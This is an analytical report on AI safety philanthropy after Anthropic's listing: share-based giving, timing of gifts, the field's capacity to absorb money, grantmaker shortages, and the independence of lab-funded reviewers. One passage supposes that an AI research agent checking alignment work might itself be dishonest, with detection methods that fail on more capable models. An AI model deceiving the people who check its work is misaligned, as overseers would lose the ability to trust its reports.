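A donor can also borrow from a bank against her shares and give the cash away now. She still gains if the share price rises, and she owes no capital gains tax until she sells. But contracts reportedly barred Anthropic's staff from doing this before the listing, and lock-up agreements commonly forbid it too, so most staff will probably have to wait until their lock-ups end.

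Borrowing against shares lets a donor give sooner, but she still bears the full risk of a fall in their price. Suppose she borrows $30 million against $100 million of shares at 7% interest, which is $2.1 million a year. If the bank requires the loan to stay below half the value of the shares, a 40% fall would force her to repay part of it or pledge more assets. If she couldn't, the bank would sell her shares at the low price. After a 79% fall, she would owe $30 million against shares worth $21 million. Borrowing therefore makes most sense for a small part of a fortune.

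### Swapping shares for another donor's cash

Manifund (2025) proposed a swap for staff who could not yet sell their shares. In its example, an Anthropic employee gives $25,000 of stock, and Anthropic's three-for-one match brings this to $100,000. The employee then trades the stock for another donor's $100,000 of cash, inside an account that Manifund runs. The employee can give the cash at once to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The other donor holds the stock for a later, possibly much larger, gift to a charity he chooses.

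Manifund thought Alice might do this to protect her giving against a fall in Anthropic's value, or because her priorities might change by 2028. Dave would get a chance to give more if Anthropic did well, which outsiders could not easily arrange at the time.

The swap needed Anthropic's cooperation, and in April 2025 Manifund noted that the company wasn't very interested. Anthropic (2026) warned that any transfer of its stock, or of "any interest" in it, was void without board approval. Listing has also removed much of the reason for a swap, because once staff can sell freely, Alice's charity can sell its shares on the market and Dave can buy Anthropic shares through a broker. OpenAI's staff could still use a swap if their company agreed.

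Two donors could make a similar deal informally, without moving any stock. Dave would let Alice choose where his money goes now, and Alice would let Dave choose where hers goes after the lock-up. Nobody could enforce the deal, and Dave would lose out if Alice changed her mind or left the company before her shares vested.

If Alice and Dave both fund AI safety, neither version makes the field as a whole less dependent on Anthropic, because the risk only moves from Alice to Dave. Either version does make money available sooner, but the stock that Alice would have swapped for $100,000 in early 2025 was worth about $1.5 million at the IPO price.

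## Should donors give before the lab money arrives?

A donor who has cash now and wants to support AI safety will probably do more good by giving it before Anthropic's founders and staff begin to give on a large scale. If their gifts roughly double the field's funding, a dollar given beforehand could do up to twice as much good as one given afterwards. The advantage was bigger in 2025, before existing funders raised their budgets, and giving early has little or no advantage for groups that the new donors are unlikely to support.

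### The argument for giving early

Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, made the argument almost a year before Anthropic's listing. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics, usually gives away 50% of his income and was thinking of dipping into his savings to give more. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Anthropic's staff may soon have billions of dollars to give.
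2. Much of the money will go to the groups he would support.
3. The more money a group already has for the year, the less good an extra dollar does.
4. A dollar therefore does more good now, while these groups still have less.

In his example, other donors will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000. He would give it all this year, because $100,000 raises this year's funding by about 9% but next year's by only 1%.

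If the good a charity does grows with the logarithm of its yearly spending, a 10% increase in spending does the same amount of good whether the charity starts from $1 million or $10 million. An extra dollar therefore does a tenth as much good in a year when the charity spends $10 million as in a year when it spends $1 million.

| What Kaufman does | Charity's money this year | Charity's money next year | Extra good from his gift |
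|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it all now | $1.2m | $10m | ln(1.2) = 0.182 |
| Splits it | $1.1m | $10.1m | ln(1.1) + ln(1.01) = 0.105 |
| Gives it all next year | $1m | $10.2m | ln(1.02) = 0.020 |

Giving now does about nine times as much good as waiting. To match it next year, he would need $2 million.

Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers career advice, before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

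### How much more is an early dollar worth to AI safety?

The table applies the same assumption to the whole field. Funders other than the OpenAI Foundation expect to give about $1.6 billion in 2026. The table holds that amount constant and adds low, middle and high estimates of what Anthropic's founders and staff might give to safety each year.

| Lab money for safety each year | Field's total | Value of a 2026 dollar compared with a later one | Value of a 2025 dollar compared with a later one |
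|---|---|---|---|
| $44m | $1.64bn | 1.03 times | 3.3 times |
| $1.8bn | $3.4bn | 2.1 times | 6.8 times |
| $24bn | $25.6bn | 16 times | 51 times |

In the middle case, waiting two years while earning 7% a year adds only 14% to a gift, far too little to make up for the lost value. Anthropic shares, however, rose almost sixfold between late summer 2025 and the IPO, while safety funding roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026. With hindsight, an employee who kept her shares through 2026 could do more for safety than one who sold them in 2025 and gave the cash away.

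Returns may also fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the charity evaluator granted $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. GiveWell lowered the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant from eight times its benchmark to six, whereas logarithmic returns would have lowered it to about 3.3. It had also increased its research staff from 38 to 79 in two years, so it could find more good grants. Returns in AI safety may fall at a different rate, but if they fall as slowly as GiveWell's seem to, the early donor's advantage is much smaller than twofold.

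### What if the money never comes?

Several people who replied to Kaufman's post on the EA Forum doubted that the expected money would arrive. Michael Dickens guessed that Anthropic had a 30% chance of an IPO by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of never having one. He thought effective altruists had relied too much on FTX's money, since young, unprofitable companies often fail even without fraud. Nick Laing expected "moderate-heavy disappointment" because few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall.

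Anthropic listed less than a year later, so Dickens's doubt about the IPO no longer applies, but Laing's doubt about the donors still does. Another commenter, who put the chance of an AI bubble at about 95%, noted that the founders and early staff would still own billions if Anthropic's value fell to $100 billion.

Doubt about whether the lab money will arrive weakens the case for giving early but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the field's funding is equally likely to rise to $3.4 billion or stay at $1.6 billion. A dollar given later would do 47% as much good as a dollar given now in the first case and just as much in the second, for an average of about 74%.

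Waiting looks better if funding could also fall. If the bad outcome were a crash that cut the field to $1 billion a year, a later dollar would do 1.6 times as much good as a dollar now. Averaged across the possible outcomes, the figure would be 1.04, so waiting would be slightly better. This is a good reason for some donors to keep a reserve for a crash, but only in cash or bonds, because a reserve of AI shares would shrink just when the groups needed it.

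### What if it goes to other groups?

Kaufman admitted that Anthropic's staff might want to fund different things than he would. David Manheim replied that the IPO probably wouldn't help someone who favours Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Manheim expected plenty of new money for interpretability and suggested funding more training in that area to prepare. Another commenter expected a strong focus on work in the United States.

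If a group will get none of the new money, its supporters have no special reason to hurry. Someone who funds protests against the labs could give the same amount every year, or wait until 2028 and fund whatever Anthropic's donors have left out.

The case for giving early is probably strongest for small new groups that larger donors might support later. Manheim gave the example of high-risk animal welfare start-ups that could use a large increase in funding a year later. MATS began with a $250,000 grant, and a donor who finds a similar group in 2026 could prepare it for a much larger gift.

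### What if other donors have already moved?

Vasco Grilo raised an objection that has become stronger since. He argued that large funders such as Coefficient Giving and GiveWell should already have moved money between years until a dollar did about the same good in each. If they had done this perfectly, a small donor would gain nothing by giving early. Grilo allowed that they might have misjudged how much Anthropic's staff would give, but he would have been surprised if they were completely wrong.

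The big funders did not smooth their safety spending very well, since it roughly tripled in a single year. But that increase achieved most of what Kaufman wanted small donors to do. It is why an early dollar is now worth about twice as much as a later one in the middle case, down from nearly seven times as much in 2025.

Anthropic's staff can also give early. One commenter pointed out that those in the effective altruism movement would understand the argument about timing as well as anyone. Many of them gave shares in August 2026, before the listing.

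### What if groups hire too soon?

Kaufman thought early gifts were especially valuable when they helped groups prepare to use more money, because programmes take time to grow. But preparing usually means hiring, which adds salaries that the group must pay every year. Suppose a group with a budget of $1 million receives an extra $1 million and doubles its staff. It needs $2 million the following year, and if the Anthropic money is late, it must lay off the people it has just trained.

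A donor can reduce this risk by giving the $1 million over three years, or by paying for things that keep their value, such as training or software. The group could also save part of the gift, though some donors dislike that. A commenter on Jenn's *The funding conversation we left unfinished* would be "furious" to learn that a charity was investing donations for later, because donors can invest their own money. The complaint is fair if the charity hopes to beat the market, but keeping a year's salaries in the bank protects a group when a donation arrives late.

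### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell has argued that donors should often wait much longer than a few years, perhaps for centuries. He gave his main reasons on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (2020):

- Money invested at 7% doubles about every ten years, so it grows roughly a thousandfold in a century.
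- Later donors will know more. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have known that bed nets prevent malaria.
- The present is unlikely to be the moment in history when money can do the most good.

Trammell (2018) argued in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* that the second reason, learning where to give, should "swamp all else" for most effective altruists.

The best time to give also depends on when other donors give. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, found that a patient donor often does best to invest everything while less patient donors fund the present, saving for the years they neglect. When other donors plan to give later, the same logic supports Kaufman's case for giving now, because this year is neglected. The late 2030s may be neglected too, if Anthropic's donors have spent most of their money by then.

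*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* disputes the first reason. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor households and they invested it at 7%, they would have $8.68 trillion after a century, so the donor does not need to invest it for them. This argument applies to cash gifts to people alive today, but not to a donor who wants to protect people not yet born.

### Why short AI timelines favour spending now

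A formula in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* shows how expectations about AI change the answer:

share of the fund to spend each year = (rη − r + δ) ÷ η

Here r is the return on investments, and η measures how quickly each extra dollar does less good as spending grows. The discount rate, δ, includes the yearly chance that the money stops serving its purpose, for example because someone seizes the fund or its managers abandon its goals. If the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, η is 1, the two r terms cancel, and the share equals δ. A higher investment return leaves more money for later, but each later dollar then does less good, and in the logarithmic case these two effects are equal.

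A donor with $100 million who puts δ at 1% would spend $1 million in the first year, and her fund would keep growing. If she thought there was a 10% chance each year that AI would make her money useless, she would spend about $10 million, and at a 7% return the fund would slowly shrink. Paul Christiano's estimate of a 15% risk of losing control of AI within three years is equivalent to a little over 5% a year.

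Trammell told Wiblin and Lempel that a risk nobody can reduce only raises δ, so a 1% yearly chance of extinction from an unstoppable cause would barely change the best spending schedule. But if money can reduce the risk, spending now may also prevent the disaster. He agreed that if transformative AI is coming soon, there is "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". If it is more than about a decade away, he thought the answer was unclear again. AI could also strengthen the case for saving by raising investment returns or helping institutions stay true to their founders' goals for longer.

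*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which humanity survives only if it has done enough safety research before AI matches human abilities. Spending early helps if AI reaches that point soon, while investing the money first pays for more research in total. If AI is very unlikely to get there within the decade, the best choice in the model is to spend nothing on research.

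Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They thought the actual rate was at most 3%. The middle estimate for Anthropic's founders and staff implies about $18 billion for safety in total, so spending 5% to 35% would mean $0.9 billion to $6.3 billion a year. In most of their cases, the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the investment income. A donor who needs a year to learn which groups are good could easily gain more than that by waiting.

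### What have funders done?

Coefficient Giving has made the clearest decision to give early, though for global health. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this "a one-off surge". Coefficient Giving's main reason was the same as Kaufman's. It expected Good Ventures and other funders to give much more in future, so it wanted to fund the best work now and help charities grow before then. It also warned that the future money depended on "extremely volatile assets" and might not arrive.

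AI progress was a second reason to spend sooner. If AI makes the world much richer, fewer people will need help with health later, so a fixed global health budget should be spent sooner. Good Ventures had also long wanted to spend faster.

Coefficient Giving lowered its standard for global health grants so that it could spend more. Each dollar previously had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and now it has to do as much good as giving that person $1,000. In August, Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant ever, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It paid $212 million of the $276 million total, and GiveWell paid the rest. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in late July, "We might grow a lot, in part because we want to spend faster", according to KSL.

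*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) advised people who give thousands of dollars a year to change nothing, and people who give millions to build other organisations that could use next year's money. The post's author, who runs a global health fund, acknowledges that the fund could benefit from this advice. The post also noted that the two largest funders in effective altruism now depended on the same volatile wealth.

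No AI safety funder seems to have announced a similar decision. Coefficient Giving is steeply increasing its AI safety grants, but in July it linked that growth to the speed of AI progress and did not mention expected donations. It also said that the delivery of health programmes is easier to expand than research or advocacy, which make up much of AI safety work.

Safety funders can commit money early without making groups spend it at once. Epoch AI's $68 million from Coefficient Giving covers three years, so Epoch can plan its hiring past 2027 without counting on a gift from Anthropic's staff.

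## Can the AI safety field spend far more money well?

The AI safety field could probably use $2 billion to $3 billion a year by 2028, less than the $3.4 billion it would get if lab money matched the middle estimate. Using even that much would require heavy spending on computing, because the number of people who can lead research, start organisations or judge grants grows slowly.

### How big is the field?

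Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people working full time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research at 68 groups, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy or forecasting at another 45. Marcus Abramovitch extended these counts to about 1,400 people in May 2026, in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

The field grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, though the 2022 count probably missed some groups. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

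The counts leave out many academics and most of the labs' own safety staff. They include 25 people at OpenAI, for example, while a later press count was about 200. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who replied to Abramovitch also thought 1,400 was too low.

Funding has grown much faster than headcount. In 2025 donors gave a little under half a million dollars for each person in the count, and in 2026 they expect to give more than $1.1 million per person. Redwood Research had about ten technical staff in the 2025 count, and Coefficient Giving has since granted it about $35 million a year. Unless Redwood hires quickly, that is about $3.5 million a year for each technical employee.

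*Grantmaking for AI safety*, from 80,000 Hours, estimates that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. At $3.4 billion a year, the field would receive another $5 billion in about eighteen months.

### Who would supervise the new researchers?

Plenty of people want to work on AI safety. The MATS training programme received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, 70% more than for the previous cohort, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). About 600 applicants reached the last stage, and about 120 got an offer.

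More fellowship places would cost relatively little. MATS (2026) offered its autumn fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, so a ten-week place costs about $30,000 before housing, meals and travel. Taking the other 480 finalists would have cost about $14 million more, less than 1% of the $1.8 billion a year that Anthropic's founders and staff might give to safety.

Jobs after the training are much harder to provide. By one April 2026 estimate, AI safety fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, more than the 1,400 in the whole field. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of the work drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and they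 rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust.

Short-term mentoring has expanded more easily, as the programme's pages for *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* show.

| Summer | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, twice as many as took part. But a mentor may meet a fellow for only an hour a week over one summer, while a new employee needs a manager all year. Someone who is willing to mentor for ten weeks may not want to give up research to run a team.

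More money may ease some of the shortage. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports that research managers are hard to find, partly because most people drawn to the field want to do research themselves. A good research manager does not have to be a great researcher, and former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Higher pay could attract more of them. The field also lacks executives, and new staff from outside the field need time to learn the subject.

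Funders can also pay established scientists in other fields, who already know how to supervise. The UK government's Alignment Project, for example, covers cognitive science and game theory, Business Today reported. A professor of game theory can take on two doctoral students without waiting for a safety group to find them a manager. But she may know little about how AI systems fail, and may return to her old subject when the grant ends.

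Policy groups have a different problem. MATS's interviewees said many technically strong candidates did not understand how government agencies and legislatures work. People learn most of this on the job, so a policy group can't teach it by running a larger summer course.

### Are there enough people to judge grants?

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving before joining the Astralis Foundation, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. If there are 50 such grantmakers, each would have to direct about $32 million in 2026, and about $68 million a year once the lab money arrived.

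The number of grant decisions matters as much as the amount of money. Coefficient Giving's technical research grants averaged under $0.8 million in 2025. At that size, spending another $1.8 billion a year would require about 2,300 more grants a year, or 46 for every current grantmaker. Eleven grants as large as the $160 million one to Resolution would add up to about the same amount, but very few groups could spend a grant that large.

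Hazell regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or be rejected because nobody had time to study them. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in the post Abramovitch commented on that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He argued that without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

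Abramovitch was not convinced, because about 50 grantmakers for 1,400 workers is one for every 28, and many of those workers are at labs or governments and need no grant. Abramovitch added that renewals for well-known groups should be quick. The Coefficient grantmaker replied that the better comparison was with everyone who would work on safety if they had funding, and that finding a founder and helping to build a new group takes far longer than reading an application.

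The blogger Scott Alexander, who has helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five groups that he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR and MATS. He asked why Coefficient could not simply pay them. Muehlhauser gave four possible reasons:

- The group wants money from other funders.
- It received a Coefficient grant recently.
- It is waiting for someone to review it.
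- It could use more money, but would do less good with it than Coefficient requires.

The last reason explains much of the disagreement about how much money the field can absorb. A funder who accepts any project that does more good than harm will find far more to fund than one who wants each new grant to match the best existing ones. Hazell has said that safety funders investigate grants less rigorously than they did a year ago, so they are already moving toward the looser standard.

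Most of the evidence for a shortage of grantmakers comes from Coefficient, which was recruiting, or from groups it funds. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. These sources can see the queue of proposals and outsiders cannot, but they also benefit from the claim that their own work is scarce.

The shortage of grantmakers may ease fairly soon. Longview Philanthropy reportedly went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical team tripled in the same time. Muehlhauser said that several of his best hires came straight from university, though a team can take on only so many beginners before it needs more managers. If the world's 50 grantmakers became 100, each would direct about $34 million a year even with the lab money, roughly the same as now.

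Funders can also divide an applicant's work among several people. An applicant usually has to spot a problem, design a project and prove that she can run it, but *What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that different people could do these tasks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pays $10,000 for a project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea. It then helps find someone to lead the work.

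The field would still have to find founders. Muehlhauser wrote that it needs dozens of new projects, such as technology to check whether countries are keeping an AI agreement and a credible scorecard of AI companies. Good founders usually have other options. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers leaving a major lab who had other job offers and might never have started their organisation if Coefficient had been slower with its grant.

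### What can money buy quickly?

The speeds in this table are rough judgments, but the order matters more than the exact times.

| What a funder can pay for | How soon it can grow a lot | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Weeks | Researchers with good experiments to run |
| Higher salaries | Months | Safety groups may only take staff from one another |
| Prizes and payments for ideas | Months | Judges, and people to carry out the ideas |
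| Large contracts, such as for security or testing | About a year | Few firms know the work |
| Training places | About a year | Supervisors, and jobs afterwards |
| Grantmakers | One to two years | Managers to train them |
| Sound new organisations | Several years | Founders and executives |
| Experienced research leaders | Five years or more | Time spent doing research |

Computing could take by far the most money. A MATS fellow's computing allowance is $96,000 over a full year. If all 1,400 people in the field spent at that rate, the total would be about $134 million, or 8% of what donors expect to give in 2026. At ten times that rate, it would be more than $1.3 billion. Much of this would go to cloud companies, or to the labs for use of their models.

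Money can buy only some kinds of access to frontier models. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but only the lab can let outsiders study an unreleased one or look inside it. MATS's interviewees said that researchers outside the labs cannot study how to add safety measures to commercial models while preserving the models' other abilities. OpenAI has said that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but a bigger grant would not give an outside group access to a lab's systems without the lab's consent.

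### Would AI research agents remove the limit?

AI agents let safety groups spend money on experiments without hiring anyone, so they could raise the field's capacity more than anything else in the table. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that many lab employees increasingly expected AI to do all AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, a safety group with ten good researchers and a very large computing budget might do the work of a hundred researchers.

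Interviews by MATS point to a smaller gain for now. Some lab teams said that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that agents now build whole software features. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents than juniors, because they could recognise badly designed code that juniors often accepted and someone later had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, and more people with good judgment about which research to do. These are impressions from 23 conversations, not measurements, but they suggest that agents could make the shortage of senior people worse.

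A simple formula shows why judgment would limit the gain:

research output compared with today = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

Here f is the fraction of a project that only an experienced person can do, such as choosing the question and checking the answer, and s is how many times faster agents do the rest. If f is 20% and agents are ten times faster, output rises 3.6-fold. Even infinitely fast agents could raise it only fivefold. If checking the agents' work doubled the experienced person's time, agents that are ten times faster would raise output only 2.1-fold.

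Checking an AI agent's work may be especially hard in alignment research, because a method for detecting dishonest models can look sound and still fail on a more capable model. The agent's own honesty might also be in doubt. Agents are better suited to safety work such as looking for ways to break a model's safeguards, because a person can confirm the results by trying them.

A funder could therefore spend a great deal on agents and get a lot of testing done without learning much more about how to align a very capable system. If AI learns to judge research in addition to carrying it out, f would shrink and the limit would rise sharply, but safety work would also be most urgent then.

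### What happened when the NIH budget doubled?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Congress roughly doubled its budget, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. The scientists affected had not expected so large a rise, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*. The agency also had to spend each year's money within the year.

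A doctorate takes years, so American universities could not train new researchers in time. Laboratories instead filled temporary postdoctoral jobs, largely with scientists who had trained abroad. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports that permanent faculty jobs did not grow to match. The number of medical school faculty with PhDs did grow, by 48% between 1993 and 2004, according to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*. But some of that growth came before the doubling, and the number fell slightly over the next two years. More of the scientists tracked in that paper ended up in industry than in tenured research posts at universities.

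Established researchers got most of the new grants when the NIH budget doubled. The proportion of investigators with more than one R01, the standard NIH research grant, rose from 22% to 29%, while the number of first-time investigators grew by less than 10%, according to an account quoted in The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012). Newcomers had less preliminary data and less practice at writing applications. *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding*, by Lauer and Roychowdhury, who both worked at the NIH, found that grant funding became more unequal from the time of the doubling and that this has reversed only slightly in recent years.

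The worst trouble began after 2003, when the government nearly froze the NIH's budget and inflation reduced its value. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* reports that about 30% of applications for researchers' own projects succeeded in 2000, but only about 15% did by 2015. The paper attributes the drop to the growing number of researchers and a shift of money to contracts and the NIH's own laboratories.

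Multiyear grants make a budget freeze hurt more than one might expect. In this example, a funder makes four-year grants and pays each in equal yearly installments. Its budget doubles over five years, growing 15% a year, and then stays flat.

| Year | Budget | Payments on earlier grants | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | $75m | $25m |
| 1 | $115m | $75m | $40m |
| 2 | $132m | $90m | $42m |
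| 3 | $152m | $107m | $45m |
| 4 | $175m | $127m | $48m |
| 5 | $201m | $135m | $66m |
| 6 | $201m | $159m | $42m |

The money for new grants falls by more than a third in year 6, although the budget has not shrunk. By then, the researchers who joined during the boom are applying as well. If the budget fell by 20% that year, the funder would have only about $2 million for new grants. An AI safety funder that made multiyear promises based on a rising share price could end up in this position after quite a small drop.

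In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen conclude that the doubling did not seem to produce a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research, and that it made some problems worse, especially for younger scientists. They argue that rapid increases do much less for American competitiveness than steady, long-term ones, according to a summary by SSTI, a group that follows US science policy. In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2023) calls the effects mixed. He does not oppose another doubling, but thinks the government should combine new money with experiments on how to award it and with careful evaluation.

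AI safety has some advantages over medicine in absorbing new money. Its donors can save for a bad year, which the NIH could not, and training a useful safety researcher takes much less time than training a biologist. People who can't find safety jobs can often work for technology companies. But safety funding is on course to triple in one year, while the NIH's budget took five years to double. The field is also adding short fellowships faster than permanent jobs, much as biomedicine did with postdocs.

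The NIH's experience suggests a few precautions. Funders could raise budgets in steps, keep a reserve to cover their multiyear promises, and set aside some grants for newcomers. These precautions cost little, but a donor who thinks AI will be dangerous by 2028 may reasonably decide that raising budgets slowly is too risky.

### Why are cash transfers easier to expand?

GiveDirectly can grow without finding new ideas or unusually talented people. Each new village takes much the same work as the last, and each family decides for itself how to use the money. The remaining obstacles are practical, such as getting phones to recipients.

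A million phones would cost about $15 million, at about $15 each, and GiveDirectly usually deducts the cost of a phone from the recipient's first payment. KSL reported that the charity secured investments in 2026 to pay for the supply chain. GiveDirectly's chief executive, Nick Allardice, described his mood as "cautious optimism" because he does not know how much money will come.

AI safety's scarcest input is the judgment of experienced people, and donors cannot simply buy more of it. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If each grant were £1 million, the Alignment Project's usual limit, a donor would need about 80 good projects to spend $100 million.

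### How much could the field use each year?

Optimists tend to cite the money they expect rather than the amount good projects could use. Hazell expected funders to direct more than $1 billion in 2026 and perhaps several billion a year after that. He thinks the field is far from running out of ideas worth funding. 80,000 Hours suggests the field could receive nearly $5 billion a year if Nan Ransohoff's forecast of AI philanthropy is right, and that even doubling 2026 spending would create work for dozens more grantmakers.

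*What's wrong with grantmaking* is more pessimistic. It argues that no field so young has ever successfully handled so large an influx of charitable money, and that the closest precedents "ended badly". It recommends changing how grants are made rather than giving less. Sceptics also disagree about which groups could use more money. One Anthropic employee has argued on a forum for effective altruists that research charities already have plenty, while lobbying groups are still short of it. If so, a donor could do a lot of good by funding lobbying groups, but she might have to give up her tax deduction.

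The headcount figures allow a rough estimate for 2028. The first column of figures is based on annual growth of 21% from 1,400 people in 2026, and the second on 40%. Each person costs donors a little under half a million dollars, as in 2025, and each technical researcher uses about another $1 million of computing a year, ten times the MATS allowance.

| | Slower growth | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
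| People in 2028 | 2,050 | 2,750 |
| Cost at the 2025 rate | $0.9bn | $1.2bn |
| Extra computing | $1.1bn | $1.5bn |
| Total each year | $2.0bn | $2.7bn |

Without the extra computing, even the faster case comes to less than the $1.6 billion that funders other than the OpenAI Foundation expect to give in 2026. Some of that $1.6 billion is for later years, and the field may be larger than the counts show. Still, funders are already counting on groups to grow unusually fast or spend much more per person.

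Computing is the weakest part of the estimate. If agents become good enough for each researcher to use $5 million of computing a year, the faster case would reach nearly $9 billion. If researchers run out of useful experiments at $200,000 each, the faster case would reach about $1.5 billion. The high estimate for lab money would bring the field to more than $25 billion a year, which looks like far more than it could spend well under any of these assumptions.

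## Can groups paid from lab wealth judge the labs independently?

Groups that depend on lab wealth can probably still criticise a lab when they find something wrong, but the money is likely to affect which questions they study. Labs also have power over outside reviewers who take none of this money, because they decide who may examine unreleased models and internal records.

### Who could punish a critic?

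Lab-linked money can come from the lab, a foundation that owns its shares, an employee or an investor. Almost all of these donors gain when the lab's shares rise, but they have different ways of punishing a group that criticises the lab.

| Giver | Example | Who could punish criticism? | Does the giver gain if the shares rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | OpenAI's $7.5m for the Alignment Project | Managers, by ending the funding or cutting off access to models | Yes |
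| A foundation that owns its shares | OpenAI Foundation | The board, by refusing the next grant | Yes, because it has more to give |
| An employee | An Anthropic engineer who gives half her shares | The employee, by giving elsewhere | Yes, on the shares she keeps |
| An investor | Jaan Tallinn | The investor, by giving elsewhere | Yes, until he sells |

An AI company has the most power over a group it pays because, if it disliked the group's report, it could withdraw both its money and access to its next model. Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. OpenAI paid it to build FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that labs now use to compare their models.

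A foundation's directors may care about the share price because their grant budget depends on it. Some may also be loyal to the company. At the OpenAI Foundation, nine of the eleven directors are also voting members of the company's board.

A single employee has much less power. About 2,650 people seem to take part in Anthropic's donation match, and each can withdraw only their own money. But they share an employer and many friends, so a single report might anger hundreds of them.

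Much of the money in employees' gifts also comes from the company. When an early employee gives one share, Anthropic adds three, so the company supplies three-quarters of the gift even if the employee picks the charity. If a group refuses money directly from Anthropic but accepts these matched gifts, its independence depends entirely on the employee's freedom to choose.

Investors often have other wealth. Tallinn made his fortune before he bought Anthropic shares, and the fund he finances supports policies that could cost Anthropic money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, so they no longer gain personally when the share price rises, though the nonprofit does.

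### How can money influence a group without threats?

Donors mostly influence a field by choosing which groups grow. Transformer quoted a forum user who expected donors inside the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and to favour charities that suit their interests. Its reporter thought PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which are more hostile to the labs' plans, would get little of the money from Anthropic's shares. Groups that do alignment research or run the tests that Anthropic's safety policy calls for could get a great deal.

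Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the latest version of that policy, has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics call this motivated reasoning because he works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He could still be right, because a lab is more likely to adopt a safety measure that doesn't delay a product than one that does. A sincere donor who agrees with him and a self-interested donor who wants a higher share price would fund the same groups, so nobody can tell from the grants which kind of donor made them.

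The same problem makes accusations hard to test. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Anthropic shares were only about 2% of the wealth of Coefficient's main funders in late 2025. Coefficient could have refused because it doubted that protests work, but a funder that wanted to protect Anthropic would give the same reason.

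Groups may also censor themselves, which is even harder to measure because nobody sees the criticism they leave out. METR, which tests frontier models, wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected its judgment calls. It had let companies leave the project quietly, objected to their redactions only when these passed a fairly high bar, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. METR takes no money from AI companies, so this pressure came from its need to keep working with them.

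Friendships and job moves connect people at the labs to their reviewers and funders. According to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their*, a post on the EA Forum, Dario Amodei once lived in a group house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano. At the time, Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. Amodei now runs Anthropic, Karnofsky works there, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

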